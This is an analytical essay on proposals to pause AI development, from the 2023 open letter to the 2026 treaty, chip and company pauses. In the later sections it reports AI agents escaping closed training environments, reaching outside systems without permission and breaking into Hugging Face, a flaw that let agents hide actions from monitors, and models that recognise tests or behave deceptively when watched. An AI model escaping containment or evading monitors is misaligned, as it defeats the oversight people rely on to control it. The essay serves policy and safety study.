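Almost none of them had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed expected one. Several disagreed with the text itself. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

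The signatories wanted the attention of companies, governments or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since none of them could easily slow down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was aiming at governments. He said a thousand signatures would not make a difference, but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations even if the moratorium failed.

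Most of them also didn't share the institute's fear of extinction. They worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, badly treated data workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, thought that nobody could safely develop anything stronger than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was enough reason not to try.

The sample is small, and people with something to say about the letter were probably more likely to reply. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the companies had not stopped and that the press was very interested, so some signatories may have mistakenly remembered expecting those outcomes. But the main finding is believable, because the same thing appeared among a different group of people in the debate that September.

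The signatories' differing motives also complicate judgements of their credibility. Someone who signed out of concern about disinformation had no failed prediction to retract when GPT-4's successors did not destroy the world. The public saw only a list of names under a text about losing control of civilisation, and could not tell which signatories believed it. The broad coalition drew more attention to the call, but also exposed signatories to blame for a prediction that many of them had never made.

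### Why six months, and why in 2023?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, but was giving his own views. He asked whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press or the internet, why they wanted six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked how people who had mocked GPT as unimpressive could now call it an existential danger.

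Aaronson got one answer about the six months, from a colleague who had signed despite being sceptical of AI catastrophe. Researchers had written papers on the safety problems of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had made them obsolete within months. They were now writing about GPT-4 and feared that GPT-5 would make those papers obsolete too. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into academic conferences. Still, people who study a technology from outside need it to stay the same for a while, and a short pause does provide that.

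The institute defended the six-month length mostly on political grounds. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up but long enough for rival companies to start coordinating. It conceded that the wider list of reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that the call for a pause would help direct political will towards them. These arguments explain why the signatories asked for a short pause, but they leave Aaronson's question about resuming unanswered, since the protocols and regulators might have been half finished when the pause ended.

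Alexis Hunt, replying under Aaronson's post, preferred an 18-month pause. Hunt argued that a government would need that long to work out a response, and that a deadline it could meet would force it to act. If the deadline was too short, the government would miss it and extend the pause, and after one extension it would have little reason to refuse another. This is how Barnett thinks a temporary pause could become indefinite, and it suggests that an unrealistically short pause may be more likely to become permanent than a somewhat longer one.

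It was also unclear whether a pause in the spring of 2023 would have stopped anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI, the signatories' most obvious target, could therefore have observed much of the pause without changing its plans. Rivals with weaker models could have used the same months to catch up with GPT-4, since the letter asked for a pause only on training more powerful systems.

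Other critics, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected exploited workers, biased systems and concentrated power. Their work on the harms of large language models was the first source cited in the letter's footnotes. The institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported laws against present harms. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews partly support this reply, since many signatories had signed out of concern about those harms. But the critics were right that a halt to training bigger models does nothing about the models already in use.

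In the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work* gave a more pessimistic reason to expect failure: people act on a danger only after it has hurt them. Physicists knew what an atomic bomb would do, but governments began to restrain nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On this view, good arguments and expert signatures hardly matter. Aaronson was an example, since he wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. The argument is too sweeping, because Berg and his colleagues stopped their experiments before anyone had been hurt. However, they were a small group halting their own work, while the 2023 signatories mostly wanted other people to stop.

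### Yudkowsky's answer: six months is far too little

On the day the letter became public, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME that it asked for too little. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, and he respected the signatories, who included MIRI's executive director. But he refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger.

Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that is smarter than people, whereas the signatories had written about "human-competitive" systems. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance when a model will cross the important thresholds, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He also argued that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human system care about human beings. One that did not care would use the world for its own ends, and he expected that everyone on Earth would die. Engineers normally learn from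 failures, but in this case nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

Getting from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. He would have backed a six-month pause if there had been a plan that needed six months, but he knew of no such plan. OpenAI's plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he thought that alone should make a sensible person panic.

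Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold, and set a ceiling on the computation anyone could use to train a model. They would lower this ceiling as methods improved, whereas a policy of pacing would raise it. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He added that he did not expect any of it to happen.

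Yudkowsky's estimate of thirty years or more is a guess by analogy with the time it took to build AI, which is not much of a guide to how long it takes to make AI safe. But his objection to six months does not depend on the estimate, and the institute did not expect to solve alignment in six months either. They disagreed about whether protocols and regulators are worth having in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought they would not save anybody. He also thought people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to be told what it would really take to avert it.

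Within days, his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, led some readers to worry about credibility. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of it, one reader imagined that AI would advance for a few years without disaster and that people would then decide the "doomsayers" had overreacted, "making it harder to ring alarm bells the next time". Another feared losing the trust of people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI. A third showed the article to four friends who did not work in the field. One of them concluded that drastically slowing down made sense, and another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. These are anecdotes, but they show that people were already discussing the downsides of raising an alarm early.

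### The September 2023 debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a series of essays on whether to push for a pause. The forum is a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander summed up the essays in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, and many had signed the March letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Alexander called the letter "a watered-down compromise" that people had signed to support one of the positions it lay between.

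Alexander gave several reasons for the lack of enthusiasm about the pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The pause would also create an overhang, and the most careful companies and countries would lose part of their lead because they were the most likely to comply. Researchers would get six more months to work on alignment, but Alexander thought those months would be more useful at another time.

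Alexander made the case for what he called a surgical pause. If researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, the best time to stop is just before somebody builds a dangerous system, and the pause should last slightly less than the lead over the nearest reckless rival. If China were two years behind, Western developers could stop for almost two years and still be first. Alexander admitted a weakness in the plan, which is that nobody may know when danger is close or how long the lead is. An anonymous researcher at a large AI laboratory wanted tests of a model's abilities to trigger the halt, but this helps only if the tests work.

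Others wanted a pause to start at once. Manheim proposed one that would last until governments had set up a regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would approve minor systems quickly and examine frontier models closely. Alexander thought regulators tend to forbid too much, and that this was bad for housing and medicines but perhaps acceptable for a technology that might kill everyone. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that large training runs needed to halt immediately, but he favoured a total stop. Such a stop makes sense to someone who expects a capable AI to deceive its examiners or to be dangerous even during testing. Alexander doubted that it could last more than a few decades, for much the same reasons as Barnett.

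Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed all of these. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and she shared Barnett's fear that enforcing one could lead to permanent tyranny. She expected a partial pause to push research into countries and illegal laboratories that cared less about safety, and the decision to lift it to become a political fight with little connection to the state of the science. She was also encouraged by how well developers had taught language models to behave. Several participants replied that a deceptive system would behave just as well around people who had power over it.

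Much of this disagreement about timing was over whether alignment researchers needed better models. Belrose argued that theorists working before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. Later developments partly support Belrose. Models can now recognise when they are being tested, which is a central obstacle, and researchers could probably have learned little about it from GPT-4. But her argument is as much a reason to pause later as a reason not to pause at all.

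Waiting for the right moment also leaves little time to build the means to enforce a halt, which was Manheim's reason for starting early. Alexander suggested that governments could begin negotiating early and sign only if enough others signed. His suggestion separates preparing for a halt from calling one, much as the AI employees' statement did three years later.

Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI companies, thought Alexander had let opponents define the debate. She told him that most campaigners for a pause wanted a long one, during which alignment research might succeed, regulators might start work, or people would at least stay alive if alignment proved impossible. Manheim concluded that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. He found this heartening because he expected evidence to bring them together over time, but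 by the end of 2026 it had not.

### What followed

No laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic released a new version of Claude in July. Musk, who had signed the letter, also launched his own AI company that month.

Officials were more active. UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act called for a global summit, saying they agreed with the letter's core message but not its more alarmist statements. In May the US vice president, Kamala Harris, met the heads of four AI companies. In July seven companies promised the White House to let outsiders test their models and to develop watermarks. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report the largest training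 runs to the government. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

The letter deserves direct credit for very little of this. UNESCO and the European parliamentarians named it, so it clearly influenced them. Its effect on the rest is harder to judge, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed both officials and the signatories. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before either existed. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month from the end of March because of privacy concerns and the lack of age checks, though the move looked like a response to the letter.

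The letter's effect on the companies is just as uncertain. Reiner believed they had slowed down somewhat, but admitted it was impossible to know. On 30 May, Altman and Demis Hassabis, neither of whom had backed the pause, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement didn't commit them to anything, but the letter may have made it easier for them to speak so openly.

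Within eight months, governments had started on several items from the signatories' list without a halt in training. But their measures were incomplete and easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A pause might have given governments time to develop more durable measures before stronger models arrived, if they had used it for that.

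## Proposals for a ten-year pause and for a ban until safety is shown

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and campaigners proposed much longer halts than the six months the 2023 signatories asked for. One would last about ten years, and others until superintelligence is shown to be safe. The AI Futures Project wants American companies to pause now, largely so that the United States can negotiate with China. None of the proponents claims to know how to align a superintelligence, and they disagree about how to use the time until someone does.

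### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for an immediate, indefinite ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, among the signatories.

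The signatories did not say who would judge whether the two conditions hold. A scientific academy could vote on the first, an expert panel could rule on it, or somebody could survey the field. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is clearly no consensus on safety, but it is hard to say how far the figure would have to fall before there was one. Many of the people best qualified to judge also work for companies that would want to resume development.

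The signatories asked for consensus that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. A scientist might accept that a safe method exists and still expect a company in a hurry to skip part of it. So a breakthrough in alignment would not be enough to meet the first condition. Governments would also need rules that scientists expected the companies to follow.

Public support is easier to measure, but it is unclear whose support would count for a worldwide ban. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the institute's own polling, though they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports it. Most Americans would therefore presumably wait for scientists to show that superintelligence is safe, while in China the government would in effect answer for the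 public.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their draft treaty in November 2025 to show how governments could put the statement's ban into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly all other countries would eventually join. The halt would begin once those two governments were alarmed enough to agree to it. Scher and colleagues accepted that the two governments were not that alarmed in 2025. In the meantime, countries could take smaller steps towards a halt, such as sharing information.

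The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in elementary arithmetic operations. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, so a company could keep running that model but could not train another like it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

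Inspectors could enforce the limit only if they knew where the chips were. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. If a country openly broke the ban, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means.

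The treaty would also forbid some AI research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it unavoidable, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations, which nobody would monitor, could in a little over four years achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

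Barnett had predicted that a long ban would need this kind of surveillance. MIRI proposes to avoid it by stopping the research that makes training cheaper. This would mean monitoring the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research, partly through interviews, instead of everyone who owns a computer. That is far less intrusive than Barnett's police state, but it would have to work for decades, and a single important discovery could undo it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

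An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the treaty and could change its limits. Those two governments would therefore largely decide when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest that they should first look for:

- an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
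- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

They add that leaders may also want solutions to other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

The record of success would be hard to build during the halt. Researchers could study existing models but not train stronger ones, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. The monitored project would presumably have to supply the missing evidence. In that case, the most important test of whether it was safe to lift the ban would come after governments had begun to lift it.

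The Council might also end the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of dropping the treaty and building it themselves.

#### Why not wait and pause later?

Alexander's surgical pause would begin just before somebody builds a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when that will be, so governments should stop development early enough to allow for a mistake. They also argue that governments need only prevent training until a dangerous model exists, but afterwards must also control who runs it and for what, which takes much more intrusive inspection. While governments wait, chips keep spreading, and countries that come to see AI as a strategic weapon may build secret facilities.

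*The Closing Window* (2026) develops this argument. If existing models cannot cause a catastrophe, people can keep using them freely during a halt. If some model can, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of chips able to run it, including small ones, which might be prohibitively difficult. This is a good reason to halt before it seems necessary, regardless of how long alignment will take. It is also a reason to worry that the best time has passed. The paper appeared in August 2026 and treats current systems as not catastrophically dangerous, but AI agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

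#### Would five years be enough?

Scher and colleagues concede that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race. They want a treaty that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and five years might not be enough. If alignment turned out to be easy, leaders could end the halt early, though they would probably still want several years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

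This concession matters because MIRI's researchers are among the most pessimistic people in the debate, and even they do not think a pause with a fixed end date would be useless if no solution had been found. Yudkowsky had likewise thought a six-month pause was better than nothing.

Scher and colleagues would not rely on a short pause, which some people think would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. They accept that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But the first systems able to do research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems' work before knowing how to align them, or find a way to get useful work from systems they did not trust.

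### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on enforcing a pause through chip design. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Holliday described it as "a temporary but durable stop" to frontier training, lasting perhaps ten years.

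Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. Today's AI chips can do both. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run models efficiently but would be practically useless for training, whether by a person or an AI system. Governments could also have them built to run only approved models.

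One way to do this is to etch a model's weights into the chip. The Toronto start-up Taalas has done so with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, according to the article *Hardwired*. Taalas claims that its chip runs this model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. The chip cannot switch to a better model, but in an op-ed for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out that such chips would become more attractive during a pause, because no new frontier models would make them obsolete.

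The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and it relies on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. They would also have to register the existing ones, monitor them, and phase them out as replacements arrived. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says he and his co-authors think governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

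Inspectors would not need to find every chip. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its model GPT-6 Astra. A country that wanted to train a more advanced model in secret would have to hide a similar number, or persuade inspectors for months that it was using them for something else. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

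These figures assume current training methods. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds each year for ten years, somebody could train a model as capable as Astra in the same time with about two chips. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers could not easily test their ideas in large training runs. If the computation needed fell by only one-third each year, someone breaking the pause would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pace of these gains limits how long a pause could last.

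The ten-year limit is therefore based on an estimate of how long governments could enforce a pause, not on how long alignment might take. The pause would be durable because a government that wanted to break the agreement could not simply restart its data centres. Most of the chips in them would have been changed so that they could not train a frontier model, and making new ones would be slow and hard to hide.

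The same feature would reduce the hardware overhang when the pause ends, because companies would first have to rebuild their stock of training chips, though better methods could still cause a jump in capabilities. The plan does not require alignment to be solved before the pause ends. It does suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips openly for declared projects. Alignment researchers could presumably work there, and ten years would give them far more time than any company's pause has.

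The plan could also give some companies new reasons to prolong the pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the companies whose models are already on the market could become privileged monopolists. Those companies, and the makers of chips that run a single model, would lose money if better models appeared, so they could become the kind of interest group that Barnett expected to keep a temporary ban in place.

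The hardwired pause would begin only if the United States and China both wanted to stop and could each check that the other had stopped. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Krueger is more hopeful, partly because voters in the November 2026 midterm elections voted against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. But these results are weak evidence of support for a pause in AI development, because people can oppose a data centre over its noise or its effect on their electricity bills.

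Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium", although he helped write a plan for a pause of about ten years. These positions are compatible because governments could use the same chips to enforce either.

### Pausing in order to negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before China has agreed to anything. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, presents a temporary pause as the first and simplest of several options. The government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training. The project thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation, and sees the pause as a stopgap until officials have rules under which training can safely resume.

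One such rule would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Another would let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier help with AI research. Officials could have such a rule ready long before anyone solves alignment, so the pause could end fairly soon. The authors even thought it might be best to skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. By December, Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

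His main hope for the pause is an international deal. He would accept either MIRI's treaty, which his group calls Plan S, or the group's own Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of how Plan A could go, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries in the scenario reach a deal in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

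Rodriguez and Cox explain that the extra decade in the scenario is meant for solving alignment, spreading the power of the technology widely and keeping its effects reversible. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

Plan A and MIRI's treaty differ most in when they would stop AI development. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project considers time more valuable later, when smarter systems could help with alignment and governance, although the risk is also higher then. Its plan makes sense if people can keep an AI as capable as the best human experts under control for five years, but otherwise the halt in 2035 comes too late.

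The immediate pause could lead to either deal, so the case for it does not depend on who is right about this. It is probably the clearest example of a short pause that could be useful while alignment remains unsolved, since diplomats can negotiate without an answer from the scientists. They need time and a reason for China to believe that the United States is serious, and halting its own leading companies would be more convincing than a promise to do so.

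The time would be short, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project argues that a pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and steal American methods, so catching up might take somewhat longer. But arms treaties can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. Six months would more likely be enough to find out whether China would join an interim pause than to finish a treaty.

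If the talks failed, Lifland would combine a slow resumption with efforts to slow China down. American officials would first have to judge whether China was determined to race, and their own companies would press them to conclude that it was. China could also prolong the talks while its developers caught up. A deadline for the first agreement would make stalling easier to recognise.

### Would rival states keep to a pause?

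Roussel and colleagues used a game-theoretic model to test the claim, made by many critics of a moratorium, that each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both, while pausing adds no risk. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it would be bad enough, each does best by pausing even if the other races. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each prefers to pause only if the other does, so they need trust or verification. In other cases the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it, or both race because they fear losing more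 than catastrophe. Both are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. The model refutes the claim that racing is always the selfish choice, but largely because it allows the harm of a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. It does not establish whether governments see a catastrophe that way. The authors cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm is rising. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

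The model does not show how long a pause could last. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that each side will keep to an agreement only while it has time to respond if it catches the other advancing in secret. If both keep adding computing power during the pause, a cheater can reach and pass the halted frontier more quickly, so the time to respond shrinks even though both sides have obeyed the rules. Plan A's five-year halt could fail in this way. The hardwired pause avoids part of the problem, because factories would stop making chips that a cheater could train with.

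### A date or a condition

A fixed-term pause favours people who want to resume development, because companies may do so when it ends unless governments agree to extend it. A ban that depends on a condition lasts until somebody with authority decides that the condition has been met, which favours people who want to keep waiting. If the United States and China had to agree on any change, either could block an extension of the pause or an end to the ban.

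A fixed end date makes it clear when a pause is over, but the date may arrive long before the safety work is done. MIRI's researchers think this could happen even with a five-year pause. A known end date also helps companies prepare to race again. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would generate training data during a pause to use later, and a company that knew the end date could time such preparations exactly.

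A condition for lifting a ban prevents an early restart only if people can tell whether it has been met. Countries would have to agree on whom to ask before any of them could show that the world had reached a "broad scientific consensus". If the standard is proof that a very capable system is safe, perhaps nobody will ever meet it, as Barnett warned. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody should build a system that can't be shown to be safe.

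Governments could also declare a condition met because they were tired of waiting. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to call their systems safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. Competition can also weaken a safety standard from the start. In the project's own example, assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed, and think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Dividing that 40% among three leading companies gives a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% limit is looser because it is based on what the United States could achieve without losing its lead, rather than on a level of risk that people would accept.

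A treaty can set a date for its members to review it and decide whether to extend it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble, came into force in 1970. Its members had to meet after 25 years to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI pause could likewise run for a fixed period, after which governments would examine the state of alignment research and the risk of cheating. They could then resume development without proof of safety or extend the pause without a new treaty.

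The negotiators would still have to decide what happens if the members cannot agree at the review. Under the hardwired pause, continuing the halt would be the natural default, since nobody could restart frontier training quickly anyway. If countries still had their training chips, that default would restrain only those willing to obey it.

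## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 two of the leading American AI companies paused part of their training without a treaty, a law or a deal with their rivals. OpenAI paused some training in the summer and again in September. Anthropic paused some in the summer and later delayed the start of its next big training run from November to January. Each company decided what to stop and when to resume, and neither planned to wait until alignment was solved.

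In February, Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy, dropping a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In June, Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

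### OpenAI's first pause

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got out of closed environments and reached outside systems without permission. After the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the projects one at a time and let each resume once it met new security rules.

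On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also gone two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

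Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported. OpenAI noted that the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a larger supply of computing power. The halted runs may have freed some of that computing power.

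OpenAI used the time mainly for security and monitoring. It isolated programs that run model-written code and cut riskier work off from the internet. Its monitoring had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. For every model above a certain capability level, OpenAI now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot rule out a mistake within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It also applied its alignment techniques at more stages of training and demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour, but it did not claim to have a new method that would solve the problem.

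OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. Outsiders could read about them, but no outside body had to approve the restart. At a briefing on the day of the announcement, the company presented the new safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of advancing "the levels of this sector" and of preparing for similar development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it placed its model Astra in the "critical" tier for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that tier. A model in that tier can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised to pause development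 at that tier until it had better controls, and it evidently thought it now had them, since it was already preparing Astra's release.

Anthropic's summer pause is less well documented. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. The pause became public only afterwards, as OpenAI's two-week pause had.

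### The second pause, and how it ended

OpenAI stopped again around 20 September, just over three weeks after restarting its largest run. This time it halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, but not the products that customers used. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks people outside the company could easily have believed that the pause was still on.

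During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own training environments. It had removed many of the environments' internet connections after July but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that used the remaining connections. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its networks and informed the makers of the software.

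OpenAI then resumed training on stricter terms. Its frontier models now train without access to the live internet and practise on a stored collection of web pages instead. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The biologists at Asilomar similarly replaced a halt with containment in 1975, but they also published which experiments needed which level of containment, so anyone could see what counted as compliance.

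Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explained that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee them. It also counted the company's decision to hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as a form of pacing.

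Outsiders had slightly more information than in August. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI systems, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

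The second pause suggests that the first ended too soon. OpenAI had spent the summer working on how to keep agents inside closed environments, and had judged its solution good enough to restart the largest run. In the September tests, agents then found weaknesses almost everywhere they looked. The eventual remedy did not require a scientific discovery. OpenAI now says that training does not need the live internet, so it could presumably have cut the connection in July, but it accepted that restriction only after another incident. If a company under competitive pressure set its exit condition too low for a problem that engineers know how to test, it could easily do the same for alignment, where the tests are much worse.

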